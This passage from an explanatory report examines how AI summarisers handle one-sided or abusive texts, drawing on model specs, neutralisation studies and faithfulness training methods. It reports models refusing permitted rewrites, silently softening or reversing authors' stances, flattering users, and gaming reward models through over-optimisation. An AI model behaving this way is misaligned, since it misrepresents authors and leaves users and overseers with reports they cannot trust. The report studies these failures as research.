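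The publishers lost on two points. The court did not consider the claim that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to make Google prove it. It also held that neither overview contained the accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, which readers could at most have inferred. That is surprising, because one of the overviews reproduced in the judgment ends with a warning about a known scheme that does exactly those things. Perhaps the judges took the warning to describe the scheme and not the publishers.

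The ruling is provisional, and Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google will appeal and considers the errors "specific and narrow". The court left open whether a company has to check an overview before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. The judges also did not consider a user who pastes in one letter and asks for a summary. That user has the original and can compare the two, while people reading a search page often have to open several websites to do so.

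### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version had a rule on "transformations", such as translating or summarising text the user has supplied. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, explains that models could transform "restricted" content, such as hazardous information or sensitive personal data, even where they should not produce it from scratch. The exception was sexual content involving minors. The obvious reason for allowing transformations is that users who paste in a text already have it, but this reason is weaker if they plan to publish the summary.

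OpenAI has revised the document several times since. On 18 August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and its strictest prohibitions unchanged.

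Objectivity remains a firm default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or leaving out important perspectives.

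Rules of this kind suit a debate better than a single letter. A balanced answer about Mill Street should include the case for keeping it open, but a summary of the letter that added this case would be unfaithful, because the letter doesn't contain it. For a one-sided source, objectivity has to mean that the summariser takes no side in its own wording. A model that summarises 1,000 replies also has to be objective in choosing which arguments to include.

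Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). It says Claude should basically never lie, or create a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements. This standard applies to sincere assertions, meaning what Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. "Performative" assertions are exempt, and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example. Presenting an argument under its author's name would not count as lying either, since Claude is asserting only that the author made it.

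Askell and colleagues want Claude to give even-handed information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in words its supporters would recognise. They add that this doesn't justify false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. They also have a rule that applies directly to softening, which is that if Claude declines part of a task, it should say so and not present a watered-down result as complete.

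In a summary, faithfulness has to take priority over the instruction to make the strongest case, because a strengthened version of the letter would misreport it.

### A hard case

Suppose the Mill Street letter had included this sentence: "Drivers from the migrant hostel injured those 60 pupils, and the town should keep such vermin out." The editor of a council newsletter pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary of at most 30 words, without comments. The false number now supports an accusation against a group of people. The word limit leaves little room for a correction, the editor doesn't want one, and the newsletter's readers won't see the original letter.

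Under OpenAI's approach, the model should help by default, and the letter is not in the one category of content that models must not transform. But OpenAI distinguishes following a user's intent from obeying literally, and Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. An editor probably doesn't want to print a false accusation against the hostel's residents, which is a good reason for the model to warn the editor despite the instruction not to comment.

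Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude could report the accusation without lying, because the author did make it. But it would also have to consider whether the summary gives readers a false impression and how publication might harm the residents. It could leave the accusation out, as long as it told the editor.

Both approaches could lead to the same summary: "The author wants Mill Street closed during school hours until the crossing opens, and blames migrant hostel residents, in demeaning terms, for injuries to pupils." It has 25 words and omits the false figure. A note to the editor could explain that police records show six injuries and that the letter gives no evidence about who was driving. But the summary still spreads an unsupported accusation, and some readers may remember the accusation but forget that it was only the author's. For a newsletter, it would be safer to leave the accusation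 out and note the omission. An official who has to know what residents wrote would need it included.

The approaches differ more in how a model reaches an answer. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character and virtue. A rule should make behaviour more predictable, which matters when a model processes thousands of replies and must treat them alike. Judgement may work better for the newsletter, where the right answer depends on who will read the summary.

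A published rule also only states what a company wants. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, describes significant gaps and gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

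### Needless refusals and silent softening

A refusal is easy to notice when someone asks for one summary, but in a batch of 10,000 replies, a few dozen could go unnoticed unless the software reports them. Softening is hard to notice even in a single summary, because the result looks complete.

Several measurements give indirect evidence about these problems. Vectara's leaderboard records the share of articles that each model summarised, but a model can fail to produce a summary for reasons other than refusal. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues found much less anger in the summaries than in the articles, but a calm summary can still report every accusation. The study by Liscio and colleagues came closer to measuring softening. Its experts often complained that summaries from a plain prompt had lost moral framing, but the study could not show whether the cause was caution or lack of space.

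Models may also refuse some people's texts more often than others'. CounterPunch cites an MIT study from February 2026 in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. Its lead author, Elinor Poole-Dayan, warned that models may also refuse to answer some users. The study concerned questions, not summaries, but if models treat consultation replies the same way, residents who write in imperfect English could be missing from the results more often than others.

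A direct test would use pairs of texts. One version of the Mill Street letter could accuse the council in civil language and the other in abusive language, with the same reasons in both. Researchers would count the refusals, then ask readers of each summary what the author had accused the council of. If readers identified the accusation less often from the summary of the abusive version, the model would have softened the accusation as well as the insults. Another pair could differ only in the number of injuries, 60 in one letter and six in the other, with the police records supplied to the model. This would show how often a model repeats, corrects, blurs or drops a false figure that it can check. Repeating the test with letters against the closure would show whether the model treats both sides alike.

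## Can offensive language be removed without changing the argument?

A council that receives an abusive letter about Mill Street may want a summary that keeps the accusation and drops the insults. Neutralisation systems try to produce one automatically. *Objective Argument Summarization in Search* (Ziegenbein, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers wanted a search engine for arguments to show short, civil previews, or "objective snippets", instead of sentences copied from angry forum posts. Their models were small and are now old, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems. The method and its evaluation still matter because newer work uses much the same measures.

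### Shortening, then rewriting

The system first shortens an argument with a version of BART trained to summarise news articles. Alpaca, a 2023 language model with about seven billion parameters, then rewrites the summary.

The researchers trained Alpaca for this by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program gives each text the model writes a reward, and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring texts more often. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was appropriate for a debate. The prompt asked for minimal changes, but the reward did not depend on the source, so a polite text about something else could score as highly as a faithful rewrite.

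The paper gives BART's input limit as 102 tokens, although the arguments had 100 to 500 words. If that figure is correct, the end of most arguments was cut off before summarisation. The figure may be a misprint for 1,024, this version's maximum.

### What the classifier objects to

The classifier determines what the rewriter learns to remove, and it flags much more than insults. For *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023) collected 2,191 English arguments on 1,154 issues from debate portals, question-and-answer forums and reviews. Three annotators judged each argument using a taxonomy of 14 labels: inappropriateness itself, four main reasons for it and nine more specific faults.

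| Main reason | Specific faults | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emotions | Excessive intensity; emotional deception | 594 |
| Missing commitment | Missing seriousness; missing openness | 735 |
| Missing intelligibility | Unclear meaning; missing relevance; confusing reasoning | 774 |
| Other reasons | Serious spelling or grammar errors; anything else | 108 |

An argument can have several faults. If even one of the three annotators objected to an argument, it counted as at least partly inappropriate, and 1,182 arguments met this standard. All three annotators agreed on 60% of the arguments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 overall, but only 0.11 for the fault of missing openness.

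Missing openness, where the author rejects opposing views out of hand, was also the most common specific fault, found in 658 arguments. A rewriter cannot fix this by changing the tone, because someone who writes that the closure of Mill Street is not up for debate holds a different view from someone who sees merit on both sides. Fixing confusing reasoning also changes the argument, by improving it. For faults like these, the surest way to pass the classifier is to change what the author argued.

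The trained classifier reached an F1 score of 0.75 for inappropriateness, close to the 0.78 of individual annotators. But Ziegenbein and colleagues expect judgements of what is appropriate to differ between cultures and change over time, and all their annotators were native English speakers.

### More appropriate, less similar

The search study tested the rewriter alone on 100 inappropriate arguments and the full system on 99 others:

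| Text | Appropriate, according to the classifier | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Argument rewritten by Alpaca with a prompt only | 40% | 0.67 |
| Argument rewritten by the trained Alpaca | 97% | 0.18 |
| BART's summary | 31% | 0.35 |
| BART's summary rewritten by the trained Alpaca | 87% | 0.11 |

The similarity measure is BERTScore, apparently rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0. The values therefore cannot be compared with the scores above 0.8 for the summaries of parliamentary debates, and a score of 0.18 does not mean that 18% of the content survived. Extracts from TextRank, an older method that copies sentences word for word, scored only 0.25 because they left out the rest of the argument.

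The percentages also need caution because the researchers used the same classifier, or close variants of it, to train the rewriter and to grade it. Some of the 97% may come from the rewriter learning patterns that this classifier in particular rates well. Five human evaluators did agree with the general direction, ranking the trained model's version as the most suitable for a civil debate in 84.6% of cases.

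Some neutralisation happens without special training. When the researchers asked Alpaca only for a two-sentence gist, the classifier accepted 58% of the results. This fits the milder tone that Xia and colleagues found in browser summaries.

Ziegenbein and colleagues inspected the rewritten arguments and concluded that most kept their main meaning and reasoning. They did not count how many did, and the example they chose to illustrate the system does not support their conclusion.

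### One post, before and after

The example is a forum post on the question "Why not ban teenage sexuality altogether?" Its author laughs at the idea, tells the other person "you sound stupid" and gives several reasons against a ban. The table follows each point through the two steps and compares the results with TextRank's extract:

| Point in the post | TextRank's extract | BART's summary | Final snippet |
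|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop people from doing what they want. | No | No | No |
| People, even children, have a right to make their own decisions. | Yes, without the children | No | No |
| Children learn only in this way. | No | No | No |
| Jails are already overcrowded. | Yes | No | No |
| Discouraging sex makes teenagers want it more. | Yes | No | No |
| Sex is not evil or dirty, and nobody should teach that it is. | No | Yes | No |
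| Parents should teach responsibility and talk to their children. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The consequences can be serious. | Yes | No | Only as "risks" |

Most of the damage occurred in the first step, when BART dropped every reason against a ban along with the insult. The remaining text was already civil and needed only a spelling correction, but the second step removed the moral claim that sex is not evil. It also added advice to give teenagers "accurate information", which is in neither the post nor BART's summary.

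The final snippet recommends openness and responsibility. A supporter of the ban could agree with all of it, and readers can't tell that the author opposes the ban. TextRank's extract repeats the insult but keeps half the points.

A civil summary could have kept the argument in 38 words, compared with 41 in the snippet: "The author opposes a ban because young people have a right to decide for themselves, discouraging sex makes it more tempting and jails are already overcrowded. Parents, the author adds, should teach responsibility and not call sex evil."

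Another of the paper's examples is an advertisement in which Poland Spring, a bottled water brand, praises its own quality controls in the first person. The rewritten snippet states that the company's process keeps the quality consistent and meets strict standards, without any sign that this is the company's own claim. Without the promotional tone, it reads like an independent finding.

### What the evaluators preferred

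In the final test, five evaluators preferred the full system's rewritten snippets to BART's summaries in 438 of 495 comparisons (89%). The researchers asked them which snippet they would be more likely to click on to read the full argument. The evaluators saw the topic and the two snippets but not the original argument.

The result is good evidence that people like civil, well-written previews, but it is no evidence that the previews are accurate, because a snippet that reversed the author's position could have won just as easily. The evaluators' comments support this, since the researchers found in them a consistent preference for correct spelling and clear structure, regardless of content.

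Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence that the snippets meet people's information needs, and that some snippets may miss the gist of the argument. A confused argument may also produce a poor snippet. They advise against neutralising text where the original wording is critical, as in legal documents, medicine and student essays, unless the user consents. They also want later studies to involve the people who wrote the arguments.

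They propose letting users choose between the original and the neutralised version. This resembles the paired summaries Liscio and colleagues suggested for moral framing and has a similar weakness. Someone who reads only the snippet about teenage sexuality sees nothing wrong with it, so they have little reason to ask for the original. The choice would be more useful if the search engine also marked which reasons the snippet left out.

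### Rewarding similarity as well

A companion study by some of the same researchers changed the reward so that the rewriter also gained from staying close to the source. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, worked with whole arguments instead of summaries and used this formula:

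reward = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × appropriateness.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The training also subtracted a penalty if the model's wording strayed far from what the untrained Alpaca would have written. Suppose a faithful but blunt rewrite scores 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for appropriateness, while a bland one scores 0.3 and 0.95. The bland rewrite scores higher overall when *α* = 0.5 (0.625 to 0.6), but the faithful one scores higher when *α* = 0.6 (0.64 to 0.56).

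The researchers trained four versions and tested them on 225 inappropriate arguments. They also hired five people to rewrite 45 arguments each. Other evaluators then rated how well each rewrite preserved the original's intent and content, and compared the rewrites in pairs:

| Rewriter | Appropriate | Similarity | Meaning kept (1 to 5) | Average rank (1 is best of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, *α* = 0 | 96% | 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
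| Trained, *α* = 0.4 | 93% | 0.36 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Trained, *α* = 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Trained, *α* = 0.6 | 37% | 0.81 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Alpaca, prompt only | 62% | 0.62 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| People | 77% | 0.39 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

(The paper lists the first weight as 1, but by its own formula a model trained on appropriateness alone has *α* = 0.)

No value of the weight *α* gives both a high share of appropriate rewrites and high similarity to the original text. Raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the share of appropriate rewrites from 83% to 37%, so a small adjustment by the developer has a large effect on what readers see.

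Although these evaluators could see the original argument, they preferred the version that kept the least of its meaning. With one exception, the more meaning a rewriter kept, the worse it ranked. The evaluators' instructions, which were to act as moderators and choose the rewrite better suited to a debate, explain much of this. The study did not survey the people who wrote the arguments, who might have ranked the versions in the opposite order.

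The human rewriters also lost some content, and their texts scored lower for preserving meaning than the prompted Alpaca's, perhaps because the humans tried harder to remove the faults. Some arguments may have no civil version that preserves all their content. The researchers suggest that when an argument consists of a single offensive and irrelevant sentence, deleting it may be better than rewriting it.

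Ziegenbein and colleagues report that, in rare cases, evaluators complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the author's stance, either by changing a single word such as "not" or by adding counterarguments. But commenting was voluntary, so the problem may be more common than the complaints suggest. The paper prints five randomly selected arguments, and the top-ranked model loses or neutralises the author's position in three of them. For example, a post against abortion becomes a call to respect every view and consult medical professionals.

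Models that also received a reward for similarity made comparable mistakes. One turned a post about why television is better than books into an argument for computers over television. In another post, someone demanded a war crimes trial for "some dumb Texan", evidently George W. Bush, and for Tony Blair. Two of the models dropped this demand and described only how the world reacted to Hitler's invasion of Poland. Both kept the post's wrong date for the invasion, 1932 instead of 1939. The researchers stress that the method is not ready for real use.

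### Scores that miss stance and reasons

Much of the related research concerns "detoxification", the rewriting of abusive social media posts. Researchers there also aim to keep the meaning, but their texts are usually shorter than full arguments. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition in 15 languages that used single sentences. A system that cleans up one sentence well may still break the link between a claim and a reason given three sentences earlier.

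In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aimed to preserve the original author's stance and intent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a reward that adds scores for similarity and harmlessness. They report that ordinary prompting often fails because models with safety training either refuse to rewrite toxic posts or restructure them completely.

Yu and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods shows the same trade-off as the work on arguments. On 671 test sentences, 95% of DetoxLLM's outputs were non-toxic, with a similarity to the originals of 0.59, while 82% of YOPO's were non-toxic, with a similarity of 0.89. The human-written versions were 96% non-toxic, with a similarity of 0.77. They may have scored lower than YOPO on similarity more because of the measure's limits than because they lost meaning, since a fair paraphrase can score low and a sentence missing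 a "not" can score high. Yu and colleagues also found that rewritten posts in public collections often depart from the original stance, so models trained on them may learn to change it too.

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) comes closer to tracking the reasons in an argument, although it asked models to improve arguments in general, not to remove offensive language. Its 57 measures include a classifier that labels each sentence as a main claim, a claim, a premise or none of these, with 77% accuracy for English. This makes it possible to compare the number of premises before and after rewriting.

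A count of premises can still be misleading. The largest model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rarely deleted sentences from student essays but merged sentences about three to eight times per text. Two premises in one sentence count as one, so the count can fall even when nothing is missing. It can also stay the same when a model replaces the author's reason with another. To detect a replacement, someone has to compare each reason with the source, as in the table on the teenage sexuality post.

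### Newer models and smaller edits

Rewriting a whole text makes it hard to see what has changed. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest edits that a writer can accept or reject one by one. During training, an edit counted as human-like only if it kept the sentence similar in meaning, did not damage the grammar and followed the patterns of human revisions. The reward combined the share of edits that passed these tests with how appropriate the argument was after the model had applied them.

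The researchers used the same 225 arguments as the 2024 companion study and gave two larger commercial models the same prompt:

| Model | Appropriate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 40% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, one round | 42% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, 11 rounds | about 66% | about 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 51% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.63 |

In the 11-round version, the model repeatedly edited its own output, and the small edits together moved the text away from what the author had meant. Without any training for the task, GPT-5 made nearly as many arguments appropriate in one pass and stayed closer to the source. The classifier still rejected 38% of GPT-5's results, and the two commercial models show the same trade-off as the small ones between appropriateness and closeness to the source. The study covers no model newer than GPT-5.

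Three readers compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked the 11-round version first in 82% of cases. They did not see GPT-5's versions. As in 2024, readers preferred a text that differed more from its source.

Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that such tools could be used for censorship or "tone policing" and could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing, especially those of marginalised groups. They recommend that a human author review every suggestion. The system lets a writer who sees "must" become "could" reject that edit and keep the others. When a council summarises 1,000 replies, the people who wrote them are not there to review the edits. An official could do so instead, but would have to read the original replies to know which edits change the argument.

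## Which methods make summaries more faithful?

Developers can make summaries more faithful before the model writes, during its training, while it chooses each word, or after it has finished. Researchers have tested most of these methods on news, but for two of them, planning and imitation, they used court opinions in which experts had marked the arguments.

| Stage | Method | Texts used in the tests |
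|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Planning the content first | Court opinions, news |
| Before writing | Selecting sentences above a calibrated cut-off | Earnings calls, customer service chats, news, scientific papers, medical consultations |
| In training | Learning from people's preferences | Reddit posts, news |
| In training | Penalising wrong words or sentences | News, chat conversations |
| In training | Imitating a larger model's summaries | Court opinions |
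| While writing | Blocking words that the source doesn't seem to support | News, descriptions of scientific concepts |
| After writing | Correcting the finished summary | News |

### Planning before writing

A model can plan a summary by listing what it should contain, then write from the list. The list can hold claims, questions the summary should answer or, for a consultation, the number of people behind each view. The lists of moral words that Liscio and colleagues put into their prompts work the same way. A plan for the Mill Street letter might read "close the street in school hours; only until the crossing opens; danger to children; wrong to trade their safety for time". A person can check such a plan in seconds and add the time limit if it is missing.

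Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, tested planning on Canadian court opinions with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt explained what legal issues, reasons and conclusions are, and asked the model to plan the argument before writing the summary. Planning raised the smallest model's coverage score from 0.41 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest model's only from 0.66 to 0.70.

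In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for news. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to list each article's topics, then added the lists to the prompts. Listing five or ten topics made the wording of two smaller models' summaries closer to that of human-written ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries did not improve with its own lists. Listing only one topic made every model's summaries worse.

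Planning therefore seems to help mainly models that are poor at choosing what matters, though neither study tested it on a large current model. Planning also makes the model generate more text. The legal prompt relies on legal definitions, and a plan for an opinion article would need a place for moral reasons instead of rulings.

### Selecting sentences with a guarantee

A plan can still leave out something important. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, put a statistical limit on how often this happens. Their method copies sentences from the source and works as follows:

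1. People mark the important sentences in about 100 sample documents.
2. A language model scores every sentence in those documents for importance, from 0 to 1.
3. For each document, a program finds the highest cut-off that still keeps a chosen share *β* of the important sentences.
4. The program puts these cut-offs in order and picks one near the bottom. The summary of a new document keeps every sentence that scores at least this much.

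Suppose a letter has three important sentences, which score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps all three, and a cut-off of 0.7 keeps two-thirds of them. The user also chooses an error rate *α*. With *n* sample documents, the program picks the cut-off in position *α*(*n* + 1) from the bottom, rounded down. For *α* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, this is the 20th lowest. The guarantee is

1 − *α* ≤ P(the summary keeps at least a share *β* of the important sentences) < 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

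With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.8, a summary has an 80% to 81% chance of keeping at least 80% of the important sentences. This is because the new document's own highest safe cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the other 100, so it has a 20 in 101 chance of falling below the 20th. The chance stays in this range even if the model scores sentences badly, but bad scores lower the cut-off and make the summaries longer.

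The guarantee assumes that the sample documents and the new one are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and drawn the new one at random. A council that marked up residents' letters and then applied the cut-off to a campaign's standard emails would break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over documents. If the council summarised 1,000 replies separately, about 200 of the summaries could fall short, including those of all ten replies from the care home. "Important" means whatever people marked in the first step, so a council that wants to keep moral reasons has to mark them.

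The guarantee makes summaries longer. With *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the method removed 37% of the sentences in earnings calls, although experts had marked only 10% of them as important. It removed 14% of the sentences in medical consultations, and more than half of the text remained in every collection.

Kuwahara and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the selected sentences from the earnings calls to make the result shorter, with instructions to keep all the information. The rewritten summaries no longer have the guarantee, but this method still worked much better than asking the same model directly to keep a given share of the important content. The direct prompt met that goal in only 55 to 70% of summaries, against a target of 80%. Rewriting the selected sentences met it more often, with summaries of about the same length.

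Earnings calls contain reasons and caveats, but the study did not label premises and conclusions. The guarantee covers whether a sentence appears in the summary, not what it means in context. When summarising an argument, the method could therefore keep an opponent's view and cut the sentence in which the author rejects it, and more sample documents would not fix this.

### Learning from what people prefer

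Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarisers at OpenAI on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Hired labellers read two summaries of a Reddit post and chose the one that better conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score *r*, and its predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is

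1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a probability of 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser on new posts, making high-scoring summaries more likely.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, reached 43%. Training on human comparisons improved coverage more than accuracy or coherence. The models trained this way also wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length cut their lead by about five percentage points. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the final training of the model with 6.7 billion parameters took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor.

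A reward model only approximates what people want, so a summariser can learn to score well without writing better summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers, each optimised more strongly for the reward model's score. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people's ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were ones people liked less. This problem, called over-optimisation, also occurred with ROUGE. In another test, the team had a model write several summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level when they used ROUGE for scoring than when they used the reward model.

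To limit the problem, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model:

reward = *r* − *β* ln(*p*_new / *p*_old).

Here *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the trained and the original model assign to the summary, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. Ziegenbein and colleagues used a similar penalty when they trained models to rewrite offensive arguments.

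The reward model was good at detecting some errors that matter for arguments. Its larger version scored the correct summary higher than a copy with people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher in 63% of cases, while people preferred it in 76%.

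The models are old, but any automatic judge used as a reward carries the same risk. DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, so it would be a poor reward for a council training a summariser. The summariser could learn to score well without representing the residents.

### Penalising the words that are wrong

A preference score covers a whole summary, although often only a few of its words are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in summaries by four small models. The result was a training set of 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations. They compared three ways of using the marks, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a marked word:

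- Gradient ascent minimises ln *p*, which reverses normal training.
- Unlikelihood training minimises −ln(1 − *p*).
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the changes in the first copy to the original model and subtracts those in the second.

As *p* approaches 0, ln *p* falls without limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of words that the model already avoids, whereas the unlikelihood loss stops at 0. This may explain why gradient ascent helped only when the unfaithful examples had a weight of about 1%, and why larger weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked at a weight of 70%.

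The table shows G-Eval scores for faithfulness on chat conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The baseline is the same model trained on faithful summaries alone:

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

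The best gains are about 0.1 to 0.2 points. GPT-4o both marked the errors and produced these scores, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever GPT-4o flags. Results also improved on AlignScore, a separate checker, but no people rated the summaries, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reliable the error marks are.

They did not measure coverage either, and their printed example shows why it matters. Pam asks Robert to collect balloons because she has to shop, cook and clean. The baseline summary included her reason but wrongly had Robert supplying the shop's address. Unlikelihood training removed both the address mistake and the reason. Task vector negation wrongly turned the reason into a request for Robert to help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

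Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, worked with whole sentences. They trained models to produce faithful sentences when told to stay with the article and unfaithful ones when told to imagine freely. Users then give only the first instruction. The researchers report a significant improvement, mainly with models of six to seven billion parameters, but they tested only news.

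They also describe errors that would damage arguments, such as inventing a cause or presenting speculation as fact. In one article, detectives believed a murdered man was a target because "it was thought" he had a lot of money at home. The summary kept the detectives' belief about why he was a target but stated as fact that he had the money.

### Why support and coverage need separate rewards

A model that earns rewards only for supported statements can do well by saying less. Suppose its summary of the Mill Street letter contains one statement that the letter certainly supports. It could add another of the letter's eight points, with a 90% chance of getting it right. On average, the scores would change like this:

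| Score | One statement | Two statements |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of statements with support) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Coverage (share of the eight points) | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| F1 (combines both) | 0.22 | 0.38 |

A reward for precision alone favours stopping after one statement. F1 favours going on, although the second statement might be wrong.

The opposite mistake is to reward content without checking consistency. *MaxIM* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of a conversation. When its developers removed the reward for consistency but kept the one for including enough information, the contradiction rate rose from 4.27% to 6.48%.

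Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to match the topics of its summaries to those of the sources. Coverage here means how closely the source's topics resemble something in the summary, and precision means the reverse:

| Reward | News: coverage | News: precision | Science: coverage | Science: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.542 | 0.681 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
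| Coverage only | 0.543 | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 0.534 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.578 |

Training on precision alone gave the lowest coverage in both fields, and training on coverage alone gave the lowest precision. The differences are tiny, but the test probably understates the danger of training on one measure alone. All three versions were also rewarded for reaching a target length, so the model trained on precision could not simply write less. Matching topics is also a weak test for arguments, because a case for closing Mill Street and a case against it share the same topics.

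How the scores are combined also matters. *SUMONE* (2026), a summariser for the memory of AI agents, adds precision and recall (its term for coverage) and subtracts a penalty for length, because without the penalty the score may favour summaries that keep nearly everything. Adding the two gives a summary with precision of 1 and coverage of 0.1 the same score as one with 0.55 on both. F1, which Li and colleagues used, gives the first summary 0.18 and the second 0.55, so it does more to discourage short summaries that avoid errors by saying very little.

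### Imitating a larger model on legal arguments

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Elaraby and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B summarise 1,000 court opinions in about 250 words each, then trained the four small Qwen3 models on the summaries. They tested the students on 1,049 other opinions, in which experts had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions.

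Their coverage score, ARC, splits each marked part into single facts, and a language model checks which of these the summary reports correctly. If *R* is the set of marked parts, then

ARC = (1/|*R*|) Σ*ᵣ* (facts in part *r* that the summary covers / all facts in part *r*).

Suppose experts marked three parts of the Mill Street letter. The proposal has two facts (the street would close in school hours, and only until the crossing opens), the danger to children has one, and the detour has two. A summary that says the author wants the street closed in school hours because traffic endangers children covers one of the two facts about the proposal, the one about the danger, and neither about the detour. It scores 0.5, the average of 1/2, 1/1 and 0/2, although it contains only two of the five facts.

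| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.408 | 0.522 | 0.631 | 0.658 |
| Prompt to plan the argument | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.679 | 0.698 |
| Training on experts' summaries | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| Training on GPT-5-mini's summaries | 0.553 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.741 |
| Training on Qwen3-14B's summaries | 0.621 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.781 |

The teachers scored 0.742 and 0.738, so the largest student scored higher than its own teacher. As few as ten training summaries produced most of the gain, so the method takes little work for anyone with a suitable teacher and some documents of the right kind.

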